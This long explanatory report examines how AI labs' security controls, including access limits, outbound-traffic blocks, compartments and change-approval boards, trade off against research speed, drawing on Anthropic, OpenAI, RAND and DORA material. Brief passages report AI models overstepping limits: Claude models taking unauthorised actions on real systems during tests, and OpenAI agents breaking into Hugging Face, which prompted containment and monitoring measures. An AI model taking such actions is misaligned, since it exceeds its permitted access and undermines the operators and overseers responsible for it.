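The time lost to hourly logins depends heavily on how much they disrupt concentration. If each login takes 15 seconds, eight of them take 2 minutes a day, or 0.4% of an eight-hour day. If each one also broke the person's concentration for 5 minutes, the loss would be about 40 minutes, or over 8%. Touching a key is a short interruption, so the actual loss is probably nearer the low figure. Only people with privileged accounts are affected.

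Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published by the security blog rud.is, the report contains the same ten controls, with Anthropic's caveats on six of them redacted. Three of the four controls Anthropic highlighted in May 2025 had therefore lasted at least fifteen months. This is some evidence that staff could work with them, particularly because Anthropic had complained in February that the lists of required controls in its earlier policies were too rigid. The redactions weaken this evidence because the hidden caveats may describe exceptions.

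Neither edition promised protection from employees who can request access to systems that process the weights. In August Anthropic also acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against state attackers who exploit newly discovered software flaws. The controls that slowed its staff were meant to protect against criminals, activists and corporate spies.

### The drive that began in April 2026

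Anthropic introduced its 2025 controls alongside ordinary work. In early April 2026 its security team instead directed a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company believed its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were running autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access rules were not designed for, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

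Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria or say how many researchers moved.

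Letting people return to their regular projects only when the security work is finished prevents them from leaving it half done, as they could with a fixed return date. It also makes the lost research time harder to predict, because a team with old and tangled systems stays away longer, however valuable its regular project is.

Anthropic reported several lasting changes. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This block depends on where the data is going, unlike an egress limit, which caps how much can leave. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic also retired shared internal services and old configurations, tightened the isolated environments where its programs run, and began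 recording more of what happens on each machine.

In July and August 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests, and Anthropic paused some evaluations and training to improve containment. Anthropic says the staff reassignments began in April and most had ended before the incidents became public. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* covered the reassignments together with the pauses, which could suggest that the incidents caused both. In April Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It did this to remove faulty tasks, so the delay did not result from restricting staff access.

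### The migration and the running cost

Most of what Anthropic disclosed about the drive is the burden of switching to stricter rules, which is separate from the burden of working under them. The table divides the two according to what each change involves. Anthropic did not publish such a breakdown.

| Change | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Finding out who uses each permission; repairing automated jobs that relied on one | A request each time someone needs access |
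| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Finding every outside connection that existing jobs need | A request for each new destination |
| Services verify each other | Updating every internal service | Some maintenance; researchers seldom notice |
| Old configurations and shared services retired | Moving their users elsewhere | Possibly lower than before |
| Tighter isolation of programs | Fixing the programs that stop working | Harder debugging |

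Anthropic's figure of 150 engineers allows a rough estimate of the first column. If they all worked full time on the drive for 10 to 13 weeks, they spent 1,500 to 1,950 working weeks on it, or 29 to 38 years of one person's work. The estimate leaves out the researchers, whose number Anthropic did not give, and the value of unbuilt features. It also includes reliability and privacy work unrelated to access.

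Anthropic published nothing from which to estimate how much time its staff lose to access controls after the drive, and over time that loss may exceed the engineering time spent on the drive itself. In the invented lab with 45-minute requests, each person loses 2.25 hours a week. If 2,000 people worked under those conditions, they would together lose about 112 working weeks every week, and their losses would match the engineering time spent on the drive in three to four months. If automatic approval cut the loss to 9 minutes per person each week, reaching that total would take roughly four to five years. Whether the drive or the controls that follow it take more staff time therefore depends on how Anthropic's approvals work.

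The two kinds of cost also overlap, because part of the migration recurs whenever the company builds. Anthropic said that its defences had to grow with its infrastructure, and each new data centre or cluster needs the same work of listing connections and pruning accounts.

### Access that contractors kept

The April drive reduced access to the most sensitive systems. Until that month, Anthropic had also left a gap in a much weaker kind of access, the permission to send prompts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the August Risk Report, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors were using the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. A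 setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages. The company set aside its own teams' conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, which left 62 suspicious transcripts. Staff read them all and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist that it doesn't know about. Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

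Fixing this would probably have slowed research very little. Contractors who tested whether a model would give dangerous answers had a reason to use it without filters, but those who compared drafts of an email seldom did. Anthropic could have given unfiltered access to the testers alone, with an expiry date and a log. It already set such limits for the small group who needed the weights, the most valuable kind of access, but not for the very large group with unfiltered access to models.

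A smaller incident that April also involved contractors, a few of whom exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. An outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes, though the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data in either case.

### Goals on the Roadmap

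Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a public list of dated commitments that the company revises over time. The public version omits sensitive details, but every full-time employee receives the complete one, so Anthropic does not compartmentalise its security plans. The security goals stood as follows on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board": most items on a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic had just added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms |
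| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A prototype of research under extreme security | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly achieved, but without matching physical security |
| A check that outputs come from the intended weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved as a prototype |

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is to record its development work centrally and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by employees and models. This could change how staff experience access controls, because a lab with good records can grant some requests immediately and investigate afterwards. That saves researchers the wait but puts their work under closer surveillance. The records could also be used to measure how much of the time spent waiting for access is idle, a share this report guessed for its invented lab.

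The prototype of research under extreme security comes closest to measuring how strict controls affect research productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the Roadmap, shows that the prototype began in February as one of several candidate projects. The company would simulate its main workflows on isolated networks at a very small scale and see how productivity changed. Another candidate was a trial in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through programmed interfaces instead of the raw weights. That trial would have tested RAND's proposals directly. In April, Anthropic chose the simulation but not the trial.

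In May the company postponed the first phase of the prototype, and with it the study of what security costs, by four and a half months because it wanted the same people to harden its existing systems. Anthropic also said that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. It had listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production, and it planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon. This plan is consistent with its doubts in May, because an inference system does a narrow and stable job, while researchers rewrite their programs every day. Anthropic did not publish the productivity results. Running workloads would reveal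 broken tools and slower jobs more readily than the hours people spend waiting for permission, and counting those hours would require researchers to work in the prototype for weeks.

At the end of November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment with human values, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up highly restricted clusters for training and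 running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

The six-week delay does not measure how much access controls slow research, although it is 11.5% of a year, close to the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner used as an illustration. Anthropic gave both security and alignment as reasons for the delay without dividing the six weeks between them, and its other research could continue in the meantime. The restricted clusters will add an ongoing burden, which will grow as more researchers have to work inside them. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

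## OpenAI's move from open code to restricted access

Anthropic has written mostly about guarding model weights, but OpenAI's longest security dispute with its own staff was about the code and research notes related to the weights. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that employees could read this material well beyond their own projects. The Indian Express carried the Reuters report in November 2026.

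### Shared code and early warnings

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Employees often modified internal tools, including the closed environments in which they stress-test new models. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not reviewed these tools regularly and did not always test the modifications for security problems.

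Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some employees warned senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, which is close to DePue's claim that AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security.

A similar exchange took place in 2026. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and the employees said that no new safeguards followed.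 The complaint concerned monitoring models rather than staff access, but it does show how executives weighed a delay against a safeguard.

OpenAI disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. It also said that it now regularly reviews its internal tools and has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed the restriction. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a lab can restrict access to its weights and still leave a lot of know-how in shared code. OpenAI did not say how much sensitive work remained in the monorepo.

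### What openness gave researchers

An engineer who fixes a slow data-loading program in a shared repository fixes it for every team that uses it, whereas teams with private copies each have to notice and repair the fault. Shared code also lets people help each other without asking first. When a training job fails inside another team's component, a researcher who can read the code may find the cause herself and send the owners a correction. Barrett and colleagues described the same benefit at Google.

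Openness also makes results easier to check. A model's score can rise because the model improved or because some of the test questions were accidentally included in its training data. Colleagues from another team can catch this mistake if they can read the code and rerun the experiment. If only project members have access, the checking falls to people who share the same assumptions and want the result to hold.

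According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic kept a fairly open research culture to attract employees and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Many machine learning researchers come from universities, where scientists discuss their work freely, and a job that forbids this may appeal to them less. Neither company has published recruitment figures that would show how much this matters.

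Open records probably became more useful as OpenAI grew. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote that the company went from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in a year, according to Gizmodo. After that year he was among the 30% who had been there longest. New employees don't yet know whom to ask, but they can search the code and old chat messages instead. The growth also increased the risk, because many more people could read whatever the company left open to everyone.

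### What openness exposed

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum that OpenAI employees used for internal discussion. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from staff posts but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they did not inform the police because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

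OpenAI has since said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. But Reuters reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so employees had been discussing it in channels that anyone with access to a single employee's account could read.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the breach, he shared it with some board members. OpenAI later fired him, and the official reason was mainly that he had leaked a brainstorming document to outside researchers. By his account, relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, someone at the company told him that the security memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason and rejected his description of its security.

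A breach in July 2026 reached the monorepo. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there entered internal systems. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, who would have had to find the valuable parts. AI agents can now search that much material, so the same open repository is worth more to a thief than it was in 2022, even if its contents are no more sensitive.

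In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's press release, OpenAI staff found the device plugged into the back of a television on about 30 September, roughly two days after someone installed it. The engineer had no authority to enter the room. Prosecutors say that he had earlier used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Reuters, citing a court filing, reported that he had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. He is presumed innocent.

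OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). If the allegations are true, access controls on files would not have stopped him, because he wanted to hear a conversation. The conference room was already off limits, but he still had access to information about the room and the people who used it, which looked harmless enough to share with everyone.

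### Tenting and blocked connections in 2025

Press reports in July 2025 described much stricter security at OpenAI. According to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, a Russian summary of those reports, even staff cleared to work on o1, the reasoning model released in late 2024, could discuss the project only in certain parts of the office. OpenAI also kept critical systems offline, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked internet connections by default, so staff needed permission for each external connection. OpenAI's research cluster already allowed outbound connections only to approved destinations in 2024, so the default block may have extended that rule.

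The loss from tenting is hard to count because it consists of conversations that don't happen, but a calculation gives an upper limit. A group of *n* people contains *n(n − 1)/2* pairs who could talk. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical lab of 300 researchers split into sealed projects of equal size.

| Sealed projects | People in each | Pairs who can discuss their work | Share of projects one insider can reveal |
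|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully open) | 300 | 44,850 | 100% |
| 3 | 100 | 14,850 | 33% |
| 10 | 30 | 4,350 | 10% |
| 30 | 10 | 1,350 | 3% |

The number of possible conversations and the damage one insider can do shrink at nearly the same rate. But most pairs of researchers in an open lab never talk about their work, so the loss is smaller than the third column suggests. If nine in ten useful conversations take place within a project, sealing the projects removes the other tenth. That tenth probably includes the conversations that are hardest to replace, such as a chance remark from someone who solved the same problem elsewhere. A lab can lose fewer useful conversations by drawing its boundaries where people seldom talk, but it needs some record of who helps whom to find those boundaries.

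No current or former OpenAI employee appears to have published an account of tenting slowing a particular project. French-Owen worked there while some of these rules were in force, and Gizmodo described the company he joined as having "a culture of secrecy that makes Apple look like an open book". His account is a poor measure of how tenting affected collaboration, because the staff roughly tripled over the same period, and growth that fast disrupts communication by itself.

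It is also unclear how well the tent restricted access. If the monorepo still held sensitive projects, as Reuters' sources said, an uncleared engineer who could not ask about a project might still have been able to read its code. OpenAI would have prevented this for any project it kept in a separate repository.

### The delays that OpenAI reported in August 2026

OpenAI's post of 18 August 2026, which refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research", is the strongest public statement by an AI company about how tighter security affects its research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. By mid-August, a significant number were still waiting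 for engineers to move them to upgraded environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

Most of these changes were meant to contain models. The post's only reference to permissions is a reduction in standing privileges, which may have applied to people or to automated accounts. Because OpenAI introduced this reduction together with the containment measures, it is impossible to tell from the total delay how much each one caused.

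The delay had other causes too. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which also noted the preliminary finding that the unreleased Astra model might pose a critical cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff had already said at a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded its security practices. In November, OpenAI again acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It mentioned safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, neither of which depends on limiting employees' access to files.

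By a rough comparison, the pauses probably caused much more of the delay than the lost privileges did. A researcher whose work stops completely for two weeks loses 80 hours. Access requests at the invented lab take 2.25 hours a week, so they would take up the same amount of time in about 36 weeks. The 80 hours is a maximum, because probably few people were idle for the whole pause. The requests' share of the delay also grows over time, because they continue after a pause ends.

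OpenAI could estimate the staff share by comparing permission requests and waiting times in its AccessManager service before and after August, using teams whose workloads never stopped. It has published no such comparison.

One of Reuters' sources said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who now leads the effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems, also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. For each month that a quarter of its engineers are reassigned, a group loses about 2% of its year's ordinary work. OpenAI did not say how long the assignment would last. In a post on 3 November, it announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint" with researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems, and more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați.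 Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the post.

### Why ideas are harder to restrict than weights

Tighter permissions do much less to protect a method that a researcher can explain in conversation than they do to protect files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's 2024 study of model weights to cover such methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that stole a year's worth of progress could match its rival with roughly a third of the computing it would otherwise need.

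A lab can block many routes to theft of its model weights by keeping them on guarded servers and off laptops. The lab cannot do the same with a training method, because even if it locks the code, the method may still exist in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it.

The size of an insight doesn't reliably protect it either, because the most valuable ones aren't always large. A training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code to reproduce, but other insights fit into a few sentences. RAND's participants said the attention mechanism behind modern language models was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation. RAND's example of a strict egress limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, would let a 2,000-word description of a method out in under two minutes. Participants also counted knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight,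 and a thief who has that knowledge can skip the failed experiments.

So the control has to limit what colleagues tell each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, which match the classes of attacker in the 2024 study. Compartments become stricter at each level from the second up.

| Level | What colleagues may share |
|---|---|
| 1 | No new limits on sharing |
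| 2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it, mostly by informal practice |
| 3 | Formal compartments with code names, access lists, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring of what passes between them |
| 4 | Encryption separates compartments; staff need approval for publications and may work remotely only from approved places |
| 5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

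They expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden and staff to start noticing constraints on their work at level 3. OpenAI's "tent" around o1, which restricted access to the project, went beyond the informal practice of level 2 and resembled part of level 3. They concede that level 5 is particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

RAND based these judgments on input from 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the others contributed remotely, and on interviews with eight people. Eight of the 20 listed security engineering or security leadership as their expertise. Only one listed AI research and only one listed AI safety, so RAND heard little from the researchers whose communication the measures would restrict. The experts largely agreed that strict measures would be costly and that strong protection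 requires them. They disagreed about whether the insights in a given lab are worth that cost.

Compartments also have to apply to software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read a whole codebase might reveal restricted material to an employee who could not open it directly. A lab can limit the assistant to what the person asking may read, but this makes it less useful to people with narrow access. The arrested engineer allegedly used this kind of search to look for documents about executives' travel, not research.

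### Three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October. Earlier that month a news site had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni said that investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected source. Security officers found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

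OpenAI said that the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman added that the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters.

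Two of the researchers had official reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was on the team OpenAI had assigned to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak talked to him on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI described Signal as a workaround that avoided an approved, recorded channel. Korbak said disappearing messages were a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The public evidence doesn't show whether any secrets passed between them.

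Wang said that OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier, but it had not done so, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is right, removing the permission would have taken a few minutes and prevented the mistake.

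Korbak said he was hearing from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is the closest thing to a staff account of how secrecy at OpenAI affects collaboration, but it is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company. The effect is still plausible, because an employee who can't tell which conversations are allowed has reason to avoid them all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic took a step towards this in October, when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in a few named categories such as model architectures.

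## Change approval and delivery speed in DevOps research

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how long its staff wait for approval. Better figures exist for change approval, a related control in ordinary software companies that requires someone other than the author to agree to a change before it goes into a live system. Most come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that published its first study in 2014 and later joined Google Cloud. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both, so that they can release changes faster.

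### How DORA measures delivery

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) used a survey to compare teams on four measures of software delivery. Deployment frequency (how often a team releases changes) and lead time (how long finished code takes to reach users) describe speed. Change failure rate (the share of releases that damage the service and need a repair) and time to restore (how long the team takes to get the service working again) describe stability. The table shows the survey's four groups of respondents.

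| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 20% | 23% | 44% | 12% |
| Deployment frequency | Several times a day | Daily to weekly | Weekly to monthly | Monthly to twice a year |
| Lead time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Change failure rate | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| Time to restore | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |

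Almost 1,000 people answered that year's survey. Nobody has a complete list of software workers to sample from at random, so DORA advertised the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to pass it on. DORA acknowledges that this method probably favours organisations that already know about DevOps. DORA also reports a 3% margin of error, which means little without random sampling.

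DORA studies a practice such as change approval by asking people how much they agree with several statements about it. It checks that the answers to related statements rise and fall together, and combines them into one score. A statistical model then estimates how well one score predicts another. The 2019 report tells readers to describe these links with words such as "drives" and "impacts", but the model is based on correlations between answers people gave at one time.

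Some of DORA's headline comparisons are also rough. DORA wrote that elite teams restore service 2,604 times faster than low performers, but it counted a month as 5,040 hours. A month has about 730 hours, the value DORA used when it compared lead times, and with that value the ratio is about 450.

### Slower delivery, no fewer failures

*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, compared four approaches to approving software changes: approval by an outside board or manager, outside approval of high-risk changes only, review by colleagues, and no approval process. The book drew on over 23,000 survey responses, according to *Accelerate Software Delivery Performance*, one reader's notes on it. Teams that needed an outside body's approval had longer lead times, released less often and took longer to restore service, but their change failure rate was no better or worse. Forsgren,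 Humble and Kim concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all.

DORA studied the question again in 2019. It defined a heavyweight process as one that formally requires an external body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that assesses and authorises changes), to approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that these processes reduced failures.

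Despite the ratio of 2.6, most respondents with a heavyweight process were probably not low performers. Low performers made up 12% of the sample, or about 120 people, and DORA did not say how many respondents worked under a heavyweight process. If half of them did, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 17% of those people were low performers, compared with 7% of the others. The statistical link between change approval and delivery performance was also among the weaker ones in DORA's model. It was significant at the 5% level, while most of the others were significant at the 0.1% level.

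DORA also asked whether people understood their approval process. Those who knew the steps and were confident of getting a change through in good time were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. A process can be clear or confusing whether it is heavyweight or light. DORA concluded that a company that can't yet replace its process would still benefit from explaining it better.

Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, also linked effective change management with more automation and less manual approval. Both companies sell automation tools, so they had a commercial interest in this result.

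### Doubts about cause and measurement

The evidence that outside approval slows teams down is fairly strong, because part of the effect can be calculated. If a board meets once a week and changes become ready at random times, each change waits three and a half days on average. That wait alone keeps a team out of the elite group, whose lead time is under a day.

It is much harder to tell whether approval affects failures. A company may create an approval board because its releases keep failing. DORA writes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding process and heavier approvals. DORA's surveys don't follow the same teams before and after a board is created, so they can't show whether approvals cause failures or failures lead to approvals. The same person also describes both the approval process and the team's performance, and someone frustrated with bureaucracy may describe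 both negatively.

Large organisations pose a similar problem. DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and thought heavyweight processes and tightly connected systems were probably among the reasons. Its model adjusts for company size, but it can't fully separate delays caused by approval committees from delays caused by software that many teams must release together.

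The change failure rate also depends on how many changes a team puts into each release. If each change has a 2% chance of breaking the service, a team that releases 50 changes one at a time will have one failed release in 50 on average. If it releases the same 50 changes together, the chance that the release fails is 64%. The larger release is still worse in practice, because engineers have to work out which of the 50 changes caused the fault.

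DORA argues that heavyweight approval encourages this kind of batching, and reported that its data supported the link from more approvals to larger, less frequent and riskier releases. That is hard to reconcile with the book's finding that outside approval did not correlate with failures. Both could be true if boards catch some faults while the larger releases add others, but DORA did not publish a test of this.

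The survey could also have missed a real benefit because its answer options were broad. The lowest option for change failure rate was 0–15%, so a respondent whose board cut failures from 10% to 5% would have given the same answer.

DORA's account of its measures suggests treating failures separately from speed. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, explains that in 2014 the failure rate did not correlate well enough with the other three measures to be combined with them in a single score. In 2024 DORA added a fifth measure, the share of releases that are unplanned bug fixes. It also grouped recovery time, already narrowed to recovery from failed releases, with the measures of speed. The book's three bad results for outside approval would now all count as results about speed.

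### Records from British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, studied the same control using companies' records. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), it collected figures from 23 firms on more than a million changes they made to live systems in 2019. It also sent questionnaires to the firms and their board members, and held workshops.

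On average, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes, which firms consider high-risk and usually send to a change advisory board. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how effective the boards were as a safeguard, and suggested that many of them schedule changes without really checking them.

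People at the workshops attributed the higher failure rate to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up, so it doesn't show that the boards did harm. A board that approves most changes can still prevent many of the failures. Suppose a board sees 100 major changes and rejects 10. If the rejected changes would have failed 30% of the time, the board prevents three failures and lets through between three and four, so it nearly halves the total. If it rejects changes at random, it prevents fewer than one failure. The FCA did not report what happened to the rejected changes, so its figures don't show whether the boards chose better than at random. Engineers may also make fewer bad proposals because they prepare more carefully for a board.

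Emergency changes offer a rough comparison, because firms approve them with faster checks. The 23 firms made over 33,000 of them in 2019, and 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the average for all changes. Faster approval apparently did little harm, although the FCA noted that staff might not open a new incident when the change was a response to one already open.

Staff can also easily avoid a slow approval board by labelling a change an emergency. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of changes overall, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA linked them to old technology, which breaks more often, and did not examine whether staff were also misusing the label. A company could check by counting how many of its emergency changes followed an incident.

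Other results from the FCA fit DORA's view. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer incidents, as did firms that used more automation. But firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also did better than firms with newer ones. Firms that did more of their development by DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA thought this result too uncertain to support a conclusion because there were so few firms. The FCA also described peer review, which DORA recommends, as prone to human error.

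### Review by a colleague instead of a board

DORA recommends moving most of the checking into the team's daily work. DORA's guidance, which still relies on the 2019 survey, and the survey report itself describe a process with these steps:

1. An engineer makes a small change and submits it to the system that stores the team's code and its history.
2. A teammate reads the change and approves it before it joins the shared code. Two engineers who write the change together can also meet this requirement.
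3. Software builds and tests the change. It can also enforce fixed limits, for example by blocking a change that would raise computing or storage costs beyond a threshold, even if a teammate has approved it.
4. The system records who wrote the change and who approved it, with verified identities.
5. The team flags high-risk changes early and gives them extra scrutiny.
6. Monitoring detects faults after the release, so that the team can correct them quickly.

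The aim is to make the normal route for changes fast enough for emergencies, so that teams don't need a separate emergency route. The advisory board stops approving individual changes and instead helps teams coordinate, improves the process and advises on larger decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

This process can also satisfy separation of duties, which requires someone other than the author to approve a change so that nobody controls the whole process alone. The security standard for payment cards and the risk framework that US government agencies use both contain versions of this rule. The approver can be a teammate and doesn't have to be a manager or work in another department. The records from step 4 give an auditor the evidence. But the software must enforce the rule by stopping authors from approving their own changes, preventing anyone from releasing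 code by another route, and ensuring that the released version is the one the teammate read.

A teammate understands the code better than an outside committee does, but is more likely to be a friend of the person who wrote the change or to want the same project finished on time. Two engineers who routinely approve each other's work without reading it would satisfy an auditor but provide almost no protection.

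### What a research lab can borrow

Much of this applies to the shared code and cluster settings that a lab's training runs depend on. A small error in them can waste days of computing for several teams, and a second reader or an automated test on a tiny model may find it in minutes. The cost limit in step 3 also suits a lab, because a mistyped setting can start a job on far more chips than the researcher intended. But a script that one researcher runs once on her own data affects nobody else, so making her wait for approval would achieve very little.

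The advice about small changes is harder to follow for large training runs. A company can release a feature to a few customers and withdraw it an hour later, but a large run lasts weeks, and some faults appear only near the end. A lab can test its code on smaller runs first, but the full run is still more like the FCA's major changes, which firms couldn't easily split up.

Letting someone read a secret differs from approving a change because engineers can usually reverse a faulty release but can't take back a copied file. DORA's recommendation depends heavily on quick detection and repair, so it gives little support for replacing multi-party authorization for model weights with a lighter control.

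DORA's measures also deal with outages, not theft. If an approval step stopped a spy, none of them would improve, but the time honest staff spent waiting would still lengthen the lead time. A lab that judged its controls on model weights by these measures would therefore see the delays they caused but not the thefts they prevented.

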